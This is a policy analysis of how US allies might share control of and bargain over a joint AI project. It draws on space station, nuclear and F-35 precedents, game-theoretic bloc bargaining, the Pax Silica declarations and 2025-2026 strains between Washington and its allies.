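On the International Space Station, Europe and Japan each give up almost half the use of their own laboratory because the United States supplies most of the power, cooling and life support. Canada gets a 2.3% share for supplying a robotic arm. The station could hardly have been assembled without the arm, but shares depend more on what a contribution cost than on how hard it would be to replace. In a joint AI project, the Netherlands would want a formula that gives more weight to how hard a contribution is to replace, because chipmakers have no substitute for ASML's most advanced machines.

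Europe built two connecting modules for NASA in exchange for the launch of its laboratory to the International Space Station. A joint AI project could copy this kind of barter and the station's rule for sharing the use of a partner's laboratory. An ally that built a 625-megawatt data center would then keep the use of about 319 megawatts and give most of the rest to the United States in return for the model.

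The formula gives each partner a share of whatever is built, but it doesn't require the United States to build what it promised. In June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the station, after Europe and Japan had spent years on their laboratories. In 2001 NASA ran over budget and cancelled the living quarters and escape craft that would have allowed a crew of seven. The crew stayed at three and spent most of its time on maintenance. NASA expected about 20 hours a week to be left for research, and Europe's 8.3% share of that was an hour and 40 minutes. The partners protested, but had to wait until 2009 for a crew of six.

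Even so, none of the allies lost its place. The station's managers try to decide by consensus. If they fail, NASA can decide most matters itself, but it still launched both laboratories in 2008. The partnership also survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian engines keep the station in its orbit and American solar panels supply much of the power, so neither country could easily have expelled the other.

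### What protected the partners

In all four cases, the United States made the final decisions on what it cared about most. Within that limit, its partners fared quite differently, and their written rights only partly explain why. Britain's 1943 veto was the strongest right any partner had, but it lasted less than five years. The space station partners had a weaker legal position but received nearly everything they were promised, though some of it came late.

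Being needed seems to have mattered more, but only when the United States could not soon replace the partner and the partner could bear retaliation. Replacing Russia on the space station would have taken years and risked losing the station, while Turkey could be replaced in the F-35 program for about half a billion dollars. Britain's uranium was scarce in 1947, but Britain needed American help more than the United States needed the ore. An ally's chokepoint in AI would have to meet both conditions, and by that standard the Netherlands looks somewhat better placed than Taiwan.

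The cases give conflicting evidence on whether an ally should build its own alternative. Doing so worked for Britain in 1958, and the possibility of a German bomb helped West Germany win a seat in the planning group. But in both cases Washington feared the spread of nuclear weapons and wanted capable allies against the Soviet Union. It might feel no such pressure over a European AI model a year behind its own. Britain gained little from its loyalty in 1945 and 1946, but it did gain something in 2006 by threatening to walk away.

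Congress also affected these projects more often than the proposals for a joint AI project would suggest. It ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, made the Multilateral Force look hopeless and almost cancelled the space station. It also passed the 1958 law that has supported nuclear cooperation with Britain ever since. It would therefore be a mistake for an ally to rely on a president's word alone, as Attlee did.

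These cases are too few to show how often the United States keeps its promises, and people who write about AI choose cases that resemble the project they have in mind. Belfield, for example, was looking for a programme with private contractors and chose the F-35. Other cases could make the record look better. Since 1982, NATO has flown a jointly owned fleet of radar aircraft with multinational crews. The arrangement resembles the one planned for the Multilateral Force's ships, except that the aircraft carry no weapons.

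The largest difference between these projects and AI is ownership. The American government owned the atomic bomb and controls who may buy an F-35, but private companies own the leading AI models. Unlike the managers of the wartime bomb project, these companies have a reason to lobby against cutting off allies, because they earn money from allied customers.

The speed of AI progress also makes the remedies from earlier projects less useful. Britain spent twelve years outside the American nuclear programme and returned with weapons that the United States still valued. The space station's partners waited eight years for their full crew and still had a working laboratory. If an ally lost access to AI for even one year, the project could replace the model it had promised that ally several times in the meantime.

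## Would the allies bargain together or one by one?

Bargaining alone, Britain won access to the F-35's software by threatening to leave the program, and Italy negotiated its own dual key. In the Intelsat talks, by contrast, European governments set up a joint conference in 1963 so that Washington couldn't settle with each of them separately. They won the power to block some large decisions and a date for renegotiating the whole agreement. MacAskill likewise advises allies to unite before they approach Washington. Some would gain much more from this than others, and nearly all of them would be tempted to make a separate deal.

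### When a bloc gets better terms

Bargaining as a bloc helps allies most when the United States could replace any one of them. Suppose a project is worth 12 to the United States and needs electricity from either Norway or Canada. The United States pays only if the project goes ahead, and in each negotiation the two sides split equally whatever their agreement adds. If Norway has already agreed, a deal with Canada adds nothing, so Canada gets nothing. Norway also gets nothing if the United States expects Canada to agree. If the two countries bargained together, they could withhold all the electricity and demand 6, or 3 each.

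Now suppose the project needs both Dutch machines and Taiwanese processors. As a bloc, the Netherlands and Taiwan would also get 3 each. But if they negotiate separately, each can stop the project, so each can claim half of what remains after Washington pays the other. If *w* is the payment to each,

*w* = (12 − *w*) / 2,

which gives 4. They do better apart. The economists Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern among trade unions. Workers who can replace one another gain from a single union, while workers whose jobs depend on one another may do better with separate ones.

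Most allies are closer to the position of Norway and Canada in this example, because Washington can find money, building sites and diplomatic support elsewhere if one government refuses. The Netherlands and Taiwan have less to gain from a bloc, but without them it would have little to threaten Washington with. They might still join for protection against American retaliation, which the calculation leaves out. Washington would find it harder to punish the Dutch over ASML if Germany, Japan and Canada had promised to respond together.

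### Why each ally is tempted to sign first

Suppose two allies have agreed to hold out for better terms. If both hold out, each gets 6. If only one signs, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both sign separately, each gets 3.

| | The other holds out | The other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out | 6 | 2 |
| Sign separately | 8 | 3 |

An ally that expects its partner to wait gets 8 by signing and 6 by waiting. If it expects its partner to sign, it gets 3 by signing and 2 by waiting. Signing is better in both cases, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma: both allies sign and get 3 each, when they would have got 6 each by waiting. The bloc can fail even if neither government is greedy, because an ally that merely distrusts its partner has the same reason to sign.

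The example also shows why Washington would make the offer. If every gain for the allies is an equal loss for Washington, it loses 12 when they bargain together but only 10 when one signs early, even with the generous terms for that ally. If both rush to sign, it loses only 6.

The tariff talks of 2025 are a rough precedent. Britain, Japan, the EU and South Korea all wanted much the same thing from the United States, but they never bargained as a group. Britain settled first, in May, with a general rate of 10% that also covered up to 100,000 cars a year. Japan, the EU and South Korea each agreed to 15% within nine days of one another in late July. Once Japan had a deal, South Korea's carmakers faced a higher tariff than their Japanese competitors, so Seoul was under pressure to settle quickly. Britain may have got better terms because the United States doesn't run a large trade deficit with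 it, rather than because it settled first.

### Deposits, repetition and rules

Allies could discourage each other from leaving the group. If each put 3 into a common fund and lost it by signing alone, the first to sign would get 5 instead of 8, less than the 6 from holding out. The second to sign would get nothing, less than the 2 from still holding out.

Washington could respond by raising its offer to one ally. It would save money by paying that ally up to 10, because it would pay the other 2 and would owe a united pair 12. To withstand an offer of 10, the deposit would have to be more than 4, or over two-thirds of what each ally hopes to gain by cooperating. Leicht proposes a similar remedy, though without these calculations. Members of his allied laboratory would commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance and couldn't take them back if they left. He thinks this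 would be technically easy but politically difficult.

Repeated dealings might also keep the allies together. Suppose they face the same choice many times, and neither will cooperate again after the other has signed alone. Let δ be the weight an ally gives to the next round relative to the present one. Holding out is worthwhile if

6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ / (1 − δ),

that is, if δ is at least 0.4. A government that expects to negotiate over chips, models and tariffs for decades should easily pass this test. But a government that expects AGI to settle the balance of power within three or four years may see only one round that matters. The belief that makes a joint project most attractive therefore also makes a bloc harder to keep.

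Governments sometimes promise one another not to make separate deals. Britain, France and Russia did so in September 1914, but Russia's new Bolshevik government made a separate peace in March 1918. The EU has a stronger arrangement for trade, because the Commission negotiates on its members' behalf and a court can enforce this. The arrangement doesn't cover defence or intelligence, where Washington has much to offer individual members.

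Allies could instead agree to share whatever any of them obtained. In the example, the 8 and the 2 would become 5 each, so nobody would gain by signing first. This is easy to do with money but not with an exemption from export controls, which Britain couldn't split with Japan.

All these remedies become harder to apply as the group grows. If each member had an independent 90% chance of refusing every American offer, a bloc of three would stay together 73% of the time and a bloc of eight only 43%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one departure would make the next more likely.

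### Why Asia has no NATO

The United States has often preferred to deal with allies separately. In 1949 the leaders of the Philippines, South Korea and Nationalist China promoted a Pacific pact, but the United States showed little interest. Between 1951 and 1954 it signed separate defence treaties with the Philippines, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and a joint one with Australia and New Zealand. Political scientists call this arrangement hub and spoke, with the United States as the hub.

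The political scientist Victor Cha, in *Powerplay* (2010), argues that American leaders wanted control over their allies as well as protection against communism. Syngman Rhee of South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek of Taiwan both hoped to reunify their countries by force, and American leaders feared that either could pull the United States into a war with China. Snyder called this fear entrapment. In June 1953 Rhee released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners to try to wreck the truce talks.

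According to Cha, separate alliances suited Washington because a small ally with only one protector had nobody else to turn to, while allies in a larger pact could support one another, leaving the United States with less influence over each. The treaties came with restraints on the allies. South Korea kept its forces under the American-led UN Command, and Taiwan agreed in an exchange of notes not to use force from its territory without joint agreement, except in self-defence. Cha thinks Washington also wanted to direct Japan's recovery and keep it on the American side.

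Hemmer and Katzenstein (2002), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, put more weight on identity than Cha does. They argue that American officials saw Europeans, but not Asians, as members of their own community. Many Asian governments also had no wish to join an alliance with Japan so soon after Japanese occupation. But the Southeast Asian pact that the United States joined in 1954 fits Cha's account fairly well, because it was multilateral and left out both Rhee and Chiang.

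For Washington, the AI equivalent of an ally starting a war would be an ally selling chip-making machines to China, letting a spy copy the model weights or building a competing laboratory. If Cha is right, American officials will want separate agreements with the governments that could do the most damage, starting with the chip suppliers. His argument should apply less to Japan now than it did in 1951, since a rich country has other partners. Still, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have negotiated with Washington separately for seventy years and have little practice doing so together.

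### How Pax Silica grew

Pax Silica is the closest current test of whether the allies would bargain together or one by one, since it covers some of the same governments and supply chains. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025. Taiwan, the EU and Canada attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by late January, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), an American think tank. India joined in February.

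On 25 June 2026, the day of a Pax Silica summit in Washington, the European Commission signed the initiative's declaration for the EU. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies* (2026) counted nine new parties that day, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten new countries that week. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a think tank's timeline, listed 25 signatories by August.

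The EU acted as a bloc in June, but it signed the declaration while the American order against Anthropic's two models was still in force. Nothing in the European Commission's announcement suggests that it tried to trade its signature for access. The Commission presented the declaration as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", shortly after adopting a package of measures with that name.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to little. It uses the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "intend" for cooperation on investment screening, data centers, minerals and unfair trade practices, and it sets no quotas, deadlines or penalties. The closest it comes to a promise about AI models is a statement that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed the declaration in December, and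 six months later Washington cut off their citizens' access along with everyone else's.

Washington has kept other AI agreements separate from Pax Silica. At the June summit, nearly three dozen countries signed a statement that favours growth over strict regulation of AI, and a government could sign it without joining Pax Silica. The United States also has an AI Acceleration Partnership with the Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, praised it that day in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the declaration and its accompanying bilateral agreements as a hub-and-spoke model, with the advantage that Washington can draw on what each partner does best. Under this model, each partner also negotiates its bilateral agreement, the valuable part, alone.

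### Ten signatures in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026 Helberg convened what the State Department called a Founders Retreat in San Francisco, where ten governments signed a further declaration. The signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the Emirates and India, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which relays the department's announcement. At least fifteen earlier signatories of Pax Silica, including the EU, did not sign, and neither did Canada or Taiwan.

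| | Pax Silica launch, December 2025 | San Francisco, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Signed | Signed |
| Japan | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed |
| Australia | Signed | Signed |
| EU | Guest, then signed in June 2026 | Did not sign |
| Canada | Guest | Did not sign |
| Taiwan | Guest | Did not sign |

The word "founders" might explain some of the absences, since the ten who signed were all early members. The EU also had a disagreement with Washington. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three days before the meeting that Washington wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk of losing some freedom to regulate. No comparable explanation is on record for Canada or Taiwan, though Taiwan's diplomatic status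 makes it difficult for it to sign any agreement.

The Europeans may have split over whether to sign the pact. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days, but by early December there was no public evidence that they had. If they do, the United States will have gained Europe's largest economy and the home of ASML without settling the EU's objections.

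The new declaration is more specific than the old one, but no more binding. Its signatories agree that they should protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and communications networks, and sensitive technology, including software, components, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile country an advantage. They also call for stronger enforcement of their own rules against improper access and propose five working groups on subjects ranging from innovation policy to security.

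Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the agreement creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Even so, a shared definition of sensitive technology can be useful to Washington. ASML's machines would easily fit it, and an American official could later ask a Dutch government that had signed why it still allowed the machines to be serviced in China. The European worry about regulatory freedom therefore seems reasonable.

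The sums involved are small so far. In March the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, a little over 1% of an equal founder's share in MacAskill's plan. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent. It also describes a proposed cargo-checking system in Panama, worth up to $50 million, that might later expand to other countries.

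Countries have joined Pax Silica one at a time, as the two-ally example would predict. But governments give up very little by signing and lose very little by staying out, so the grouping can't show how allies would behave if votes, chips and model weights were at stake. Bigger rewards may come through separate deals. Qatar reached its chip deal with Washington in the same month as it signed in San Francisco, though there is no evidence that one was given in exchange for the other.

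### Sovereignty alone or together

Supporters of Pax Silica say it makes its members more independent. When India joined in February, Helberg said the signatories "say no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). In November Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, said that no country builds technological sovereignty in isolation and used the phrase "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026).

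This is a good argument about minerals and chips, because no country can make an advanced processor alone and several suppliers are safer than one. It is weaker for frontier models, because the allies depend mainly on the United States for them. For example, having more Australian mines to buy from would not have given a British hospital access to Fable in June.

Leicht doubts that mutual dependence restrains the present administration at all, because its decisions follow domestic concerns and personal loyalties more than economic interest. He nonetheless thinks that access deals and closer ties with American companies are the allies' best option for now. An ally that followed this advice would negotiate with Washington on its own, which would make the allies less likely to bargain as a bloc in the future he fears.

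### Who would break away?

Leicht's doubts about Britain, Japan and South Korea rest on their need for American protection and the state of their relations with Washington. He considers Britain the easiest to tempt, since it is the ally most likely to meet American security standards. He asks whether it would turn down large data center investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Britain might decline to join a bloc at all and negotiate with Washington alone.

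Events since then mostly support him. All three countries signed both Pax Silica declarations. Britain sought an exemption for itself during the June cut-off, and Japan and South Korea have continued to fund projects in the United States under their investment pledges. None of the three has offered substantial funding for an allied laboratory, though Leicht's cost estimate would deter most governments anyway.

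His core group looks less solid than he suggests. He counts on the EU, Canada and Australia, but Australia has signed everything that Britain has. It also relies on American intelligence and is waiting to buy American nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact. If dependence on the United States makes Japan an unreliable partner, it should make Australia one too. The Netherlands and Germany might also prefer their own arrangements on chips, whatever the European Commission decided.

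But Washington turned Britain down in June, which is one piece of evidence on the other side. In the example's terms, nobody offered Britain the 8. An ally with nothing to gain by leaving may as well stay with the others, and a few more such refusals could do more to unite the allies than any treaty. Leicht allows for this, noting how quickly Canada's relations with the United States soured and wondering who else might join after another such episode.

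But Washington had little reason to offer Britain concessions for its loyalty in June, because the allies had not formed a bloc. If they did, American officials would have a reason to start making offers. Britain might then gain more from the bloc than its most loyal members do, by threatening to join and then accepting a better deal from Washington.

### Unity before the first meeting

The timing of MacAskill's advice makes sense. Once Washington has circulated a draft, each government will bargain separately for the change it most wants. Allies that had already agreed on a common position would be harder to divide, and they could prepare that position privately before any of them had to choose publicly between the United States and a bloc.

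The allies wouldn't all have to agree on everything to bargain together. Under his plan, four of the eight allied founders could block a major decision once the project existed. Before then, a bloc would have bargaining power only if Washington couldn't comfortably go ahead without its members. Four governments that could offer only money wouldn't meet that condition. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan together would come much closer, because the project would struggle to get new chips without them. According to Cha's theory, these are also the governments that Washington would approach separately.

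The plan would make it harder for the allies to bargain together because it reserves its strongest rights for founders. This reward for signing early is much like the 8 in the example. The plan also leaves out France and Taiwan, which would then have good reason to make their own arrangements. To follow MacAskill's advice, Germany and Japan might have to turn down founders' seats until the United States had made acceptable offers to France and Taiwan.

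## Have the strains since 2025 pulled the alliance apart?

Even if the allies bargained as a bloc, they would have to decide whether to trust the United States to keep an agreement it signed. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has threatened most of the governments that a joint project would need. Few of these disputes were about AI, but they are the best recent evidence of how the United States treats its allies when they disagree.

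### Tariffs after the deal

In July 2025 President Trump threatened to impose a 30% tariff on European goods. Later that month he and Ursula von der Leyen settled on 15% for most EU exports, and the EU agreed to drop its tariffs on American industrial goods. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

The EU took almost a year to carry out its side of the trade deal with the US. Its member states gave final approval on 25 June 2026, nine days before a deadline Trump had set, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). A US Supreme Court ruling and Trump's threats over Greenland had delayed it.

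In that February 2026 ruling, the court decided that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. The same day, Trump announced a temporary 10% tariff on all countries under a different law, along with investigations that could justify longer-lasting tariffs, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff*. A trade court declared the temporary tariff unlawful in May, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but it remained in effect until July. Tariffs of 10% and 12.5% based on the new investigations then replaced it, according to Dorsey, another law firm. Euronews expected Brussels to accept them in *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026).

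In late November the US trade representative presented a plan that would set a 15% tariff on the EU products it covers, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trumps Handelspolitik* (2026). By then US duties on European steel and aluminium had reached as much as 50%, according to Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026).

The administration can argue that it is keeping its word, since 15% is the rate in the 2025 deal. After the Supreme Court ruling, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he did not plan to raise tariffs above existing levels, according to RegFollower. But the EU gave up its own tariffs in return for a ceiling on American ones, and must now follow each new American investigation to learn whether that ceiling still holds.

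### Digital rules and pressure on Canada

In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with new tariffs and limits on American chip exports. For European governments thinking about AI, the threat to chips was more serious. In December the European Commission still fined Elon Musk's platform X 120 million euros under the EU's law on large online platforms. The US Trade Representative's office then named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including the AI model developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, among them Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law.

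The EU kept the law, but in November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying parts of its AI Act, partly because of American pressure and partly because European companies had asked for a delay. The dispute is still open, because Greer listed discrimination against American technology firms as a subject of his new investigations.

Canada gave way sooner and gained little from it. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada withdrew the tax within days. In October he broke them off again over a television advertisement in which the province of Ontario criticised tariffs. He had also spoken repeatedly of making Canada the 51st American state. In January 2026, after Mark Carney reached a limited trade deal with China, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Canadian goods. Carney replied that he was not seeking a free-trade agreement with China, and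 Trump had not imposed the tariff when the Supreme Court ruled a month later. The ruling left American duties on Canadian steel, aluminium and cars in place, because they rest on another law.

### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing part of Denmark, a NATO member. From January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking it by force. A year later he threatened eight European countries, including Denmark, with tariffs of 10%, rising to 25%, until the United States could buy the island. The European Parliament stopped work on the EU's trade deal with the United States, and EU governments considered retaliating against 93 billion euros' worth of American goods. Within days Trump ruled out force, and he withdrew the tariff threat after meeting NATO's secretary general.

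Months of quiet talks followed, and on 22 September 2026 Trump signed an agreement with the leaders of Denmark and Greenland. ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026) sets out the terms. The United States may expand its existing base at Pituffik, open defence areas at two other named places and perhaps add more. No country outside NATO may have a military installation on the island. The agreement reaffirms Danish sovereignty, has no end date and takes effect only after the necessary Danish and Greenlandic parliamentary approval.

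Trump described the deal as "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland", according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026). The signed terms fall well short of that. The White House's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026) amends an April 1951 agreement that already let the United States set up defence areas in Greenland with Danish consent.

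Denmark kept Greenland and gave up fairly little. But belonging to NATO had not prevented the United States, the alliance's strongest member, from threatening Danish territory. A quick and fairly united European response probably did more than NATO membership to end the threat, and a fall in American share prices may have helped.

### Doubts about defence

In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told NATO members that the United States could no longer focus mainly on Europe's security. The next month Washington stopped sending arms and intelligence to Ukraine for about a week. At their summit in June, NATO members promised to raise defence and related spending to 5% of economic output by 2035, as Trump had demanded, and repeated their commitment to defend one another. A year later EUISS (2026), the EU's security think tank, argued that Europe had to become able to deter Russia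 with much less American help. It thought Europe was rich enough to do so, provided governments sustained the effort.

*How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.* (Gubbala and DeSilver, 2026) describes a different quarrel. Early in 2026 Trump threatened South Korea with a 25% tariff unless its legislature approved a trade deal, which it did. In August he ordered the Pentagon to scale back annual joint exercises, citing South Korea's apparent reluctance to help in the war against Iran. President Lee Jae Myung repeated his call for military independence from the United States in response. South Korea had run into both of the dangers Snyder described, because it tried to stay out of an ally's war and the ally then reduced its support.

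### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

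Nothing announced so far takes anything away from the allies, and an incident channel might protect them too. They have more reason to worry about what could come next. For example, Washington might offer China more chips in return for limits on training, then expect European and Japanese laboratories to follow limits their governments had no part in setting. Taiwan, which was waiting for American arms when Trump met Xi in May, would be the most exposed.

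Allies have feared before that Washington would deal with a rival without them. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which would stop West Germany from building a bomb. The German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, had complained earlier that year of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. West Germany signed in 1969, after gaining a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. In July 1971, Japan's prime minister learned only minutes in advance that President Nixon would announce a visit to China.

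Allies can also deal with China themselves. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Osmonbekov that before the Évian summit, President Macron was trying to gain some leverage by playing China off against the United States.

### What allied publics think

In early 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 42,151 adults in 36 countries whether the United States was a reliable partner to their country. The table gives the percentages who called it very or somewhat reliable, as reported in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026).

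| | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68 | 83 | 35 |
| France | 65 | 62 | 27 |
| Germany | 72 | 83 | 39 |
| Netherlands | 80 | 88 | 41 |
| UK | 72 | 82 | 49 |
| Australia | 63 | 79 | 37 |
| Japan | 76 | 76 | 59 |
| South Korea | 58 | 83 | 57 |

The 2022 figures are a high baseline because Joe Biden was president and the United States was arming Ukraine. South Korea's 26-point fall since then only returns it to its 2021 level, but Canada and the European countries in the table are now far below theirs.

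Asian allies have kept more trust in the United States than European ones, but Australia doesn't fit this regional pattern. Australian trust is at its lowest in two decades, at 36%, according to the Lowy Institute. Having a dangerous neighbour may explain the differences better than region does. Japan and South Korea have one, and so does Poland, where 57% still call the United States reliable. Sweden is an exception. It is close to Russia, but its figure fell from 83% to 31%.

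Other surveys asked Europeans how they see their relationship with the United States. In May 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, polled nearly 20,000 people in 15 countries. Only 11% saw the United States as an ally, down from 22% in November 2024, according to CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally*. Half called it a "necessary partner", and a quarter called it a rival or adversary. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, found that 73% of EU citizens wanted the EU to go its own way, up from 63% in 2024. Yet in the same survey 31% named the United States as the EU's most important ally, more than any other country. The two polls are compatible, since people can depend on a country without feeling it is on their side.

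In South Korea, the Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in February, before the war with Iran began. A record 97.1% supported the alliance, and 59% believed the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them, about ten points more than a year earlier. Despite this greater confidence, a record 80% wanted South Korea to have its own nuclear weapons. Pew began its interviews a few days into the war and found that 55% of South Koreans had an unfavourable view of the United States, the first majority in over 20 years. Even so, 84% called it their most important ally.

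Japanese opinion of the United States depends heavily on the question asked. In a mail survey of 1,899 people by the newspaper Asahi in early 2025, only 15% believed the United States would protect Japan in an emergency, according to Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Reports*. Another 77% doubted it, compared with just over 60% in earlier surveys that used different methods. A year later, 59% told Pew that the United States was a reliable partner. Many Japanese seem to trust the United States in ordinary business but not in a war.

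### What governments and companies did

Some European governments have begun replacing American suppliers, in line with the European polls. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved about 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's software in 2025, and in January 2026 the French government told its departments to replace American video-calling services by 2027. But the research firm Synergy estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70% of the European cloud market and European providers only 15%. NATO also chose American suppliers that year, buying Palantir's Maven system for its military headquarters in March and selecting Google for a secure cloud in November.

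Defence orders were mixed as well. Denmark chose a Franco-Italian air-defence system over the American Patriot in September 2025. A month later, with the threat to Greenland unresolved, it ordered 16 more F-35s. Spain ruled out buying the F-35.

Some allies also limited the intelligence they shared with the United States. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said in October 2025 that they sometimes told the Americans less than before. The next month CNN reported that Britain had stopped passing on information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes on them. Otherwise, the allies and the United States continued to exchange a large amount of intelligence every day.

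The clearest change is that America's allies have strengthened their ties with one another. Britain and Canada both signed security partnerships with the EU in mid-2025. Britain and France agreed that July that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and Australia chose Japanese frigates in August. These agreements give the allies a second source of support while keeping their ties to the United States. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes the same approach to AI at Évian, where the other G7 members wanted to depend less on American technology while still cooperating with the United States.

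Despite voters' anger, EU governments approved the trade deal and the Commission joined Pax Silica on the same day, during the June cut-off.

Part of the explanation is the cost of switching. Denmark had already bought 27 F-35s, along with training and spare parts, so buying 16 more was cheaper than adding a second type of fighter. A ministry that runs on Microsoft's cloud has a similar problem. Voters who want independence may also be unwilling to pay for it. In the ECFR poll, 63% of Italians and 56% of Germans opposed cutting other public spending to pay for defence, according to Cyprus Mail (2026).

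Majorities of Europeans in every country polled except Bulgaria also expected relations to improve once Trump left office. Kobzová and Zerka conclude in *Home Alone* (2026) that Europeans want to rely more on themselves but do not expect a permanent break. A government that shares this view has good reason to keep its American contracts and wait.

### Will dependence hold them together?

One view is that the alliance will last because its members have no alternative. In the Asan poll, 71% of South Korean respondents picked the United States and 11% picked China when asked to choose between the two. Perhaps the most striking evidence is that Denmark signed an agreement with the United States that has no end date, even though the US government had recently threatened to take Danish territory.

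However, rivalry with China unites the allies less than it did. The 71% was down 14 points from a year earlier. ECFR's *How Trump is making China great again* reports that more people around the world now see China as an ally or a necessary partner. Allied governments will also find it harder to justify sacrifices in a contest with China if Washington is negotiating with Beijing on its own.

Others think the damage to trust rules out serious joint commitments. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) argues that the G7 can use its economic weight only if its members trust one another enough and can discuss every subject, and that neither condition has held since Trump returned to office. France avoided a quarrel at Évian partly by leaving difficult subjects off the agenda, including broad rules for digital technology. The article proposes a permanent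 alliance of market economies without the United States or China, built on trade ties between the EU and the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact.

Trust has recovered before, sometimes quickly. The share of Germans who told Pew Research Center that American policy took account of the interests of countries like theirs rose from 19% in 2018, during Trump's first term, to 51% in 2021, under Biden. Among South Koreans, favourable views of the United States rose from 46% in 2003 to 78% in 2009. But these figures also show how much trust depends on who is president. Pew's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* finds that opinions of the country now follow opinions of its president more closely. Trust that changes with the president is little help to a project that might last twenty years.

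Distrust does more damage to commitments that require a large payment at the start than to those paid for as they go. Suppose an ally pays 10 at the start and receives 2 each year until the United States breaks the agreement. If the chance of a break is 5% a year, the ally can expect to receive 40 in total. If the chance is 25%, it can expect only 8, less than it paid. A customer who pays for a model month by month loses very little when the agreement ends, so the same distrust hardly affects that purchase.

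This fits what the allies have done. They still buy American cloud services and accept American tariffs, because stopping would hurt them immediately. The Greenland agreement is only a partial exception, since it mostly gives the United States rights in Denmark's territory and depends little on future American generosity. A joint AI project would differ because the allies would pay for data centers and give up some of their own AI training now, in return for votes and access that Washington would have to respect for many years. Dependence on the United States may keep them in the alliance without making them willing to accept those terms.

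### What a Democratic Congress can promise

The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their voters largely share the allies' complaint. Only 24% of Democrats told Pew that American foreign policy takes other countries' interests into account, compared with 70% of Republicans. The new majorities can hold hearings on an order like the one in June and refuse to pay for policies they dislike. But Trump can veto their bills until his term ends in January 2029, and they would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override him.

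Existing law also gives the president wide powers over tariffs and exports, which he can use without a new vote in Congress. The tariff dispute suggests that such powers are hard to take away, because when the Supreme Court stopped him from using one law, he turned to others.

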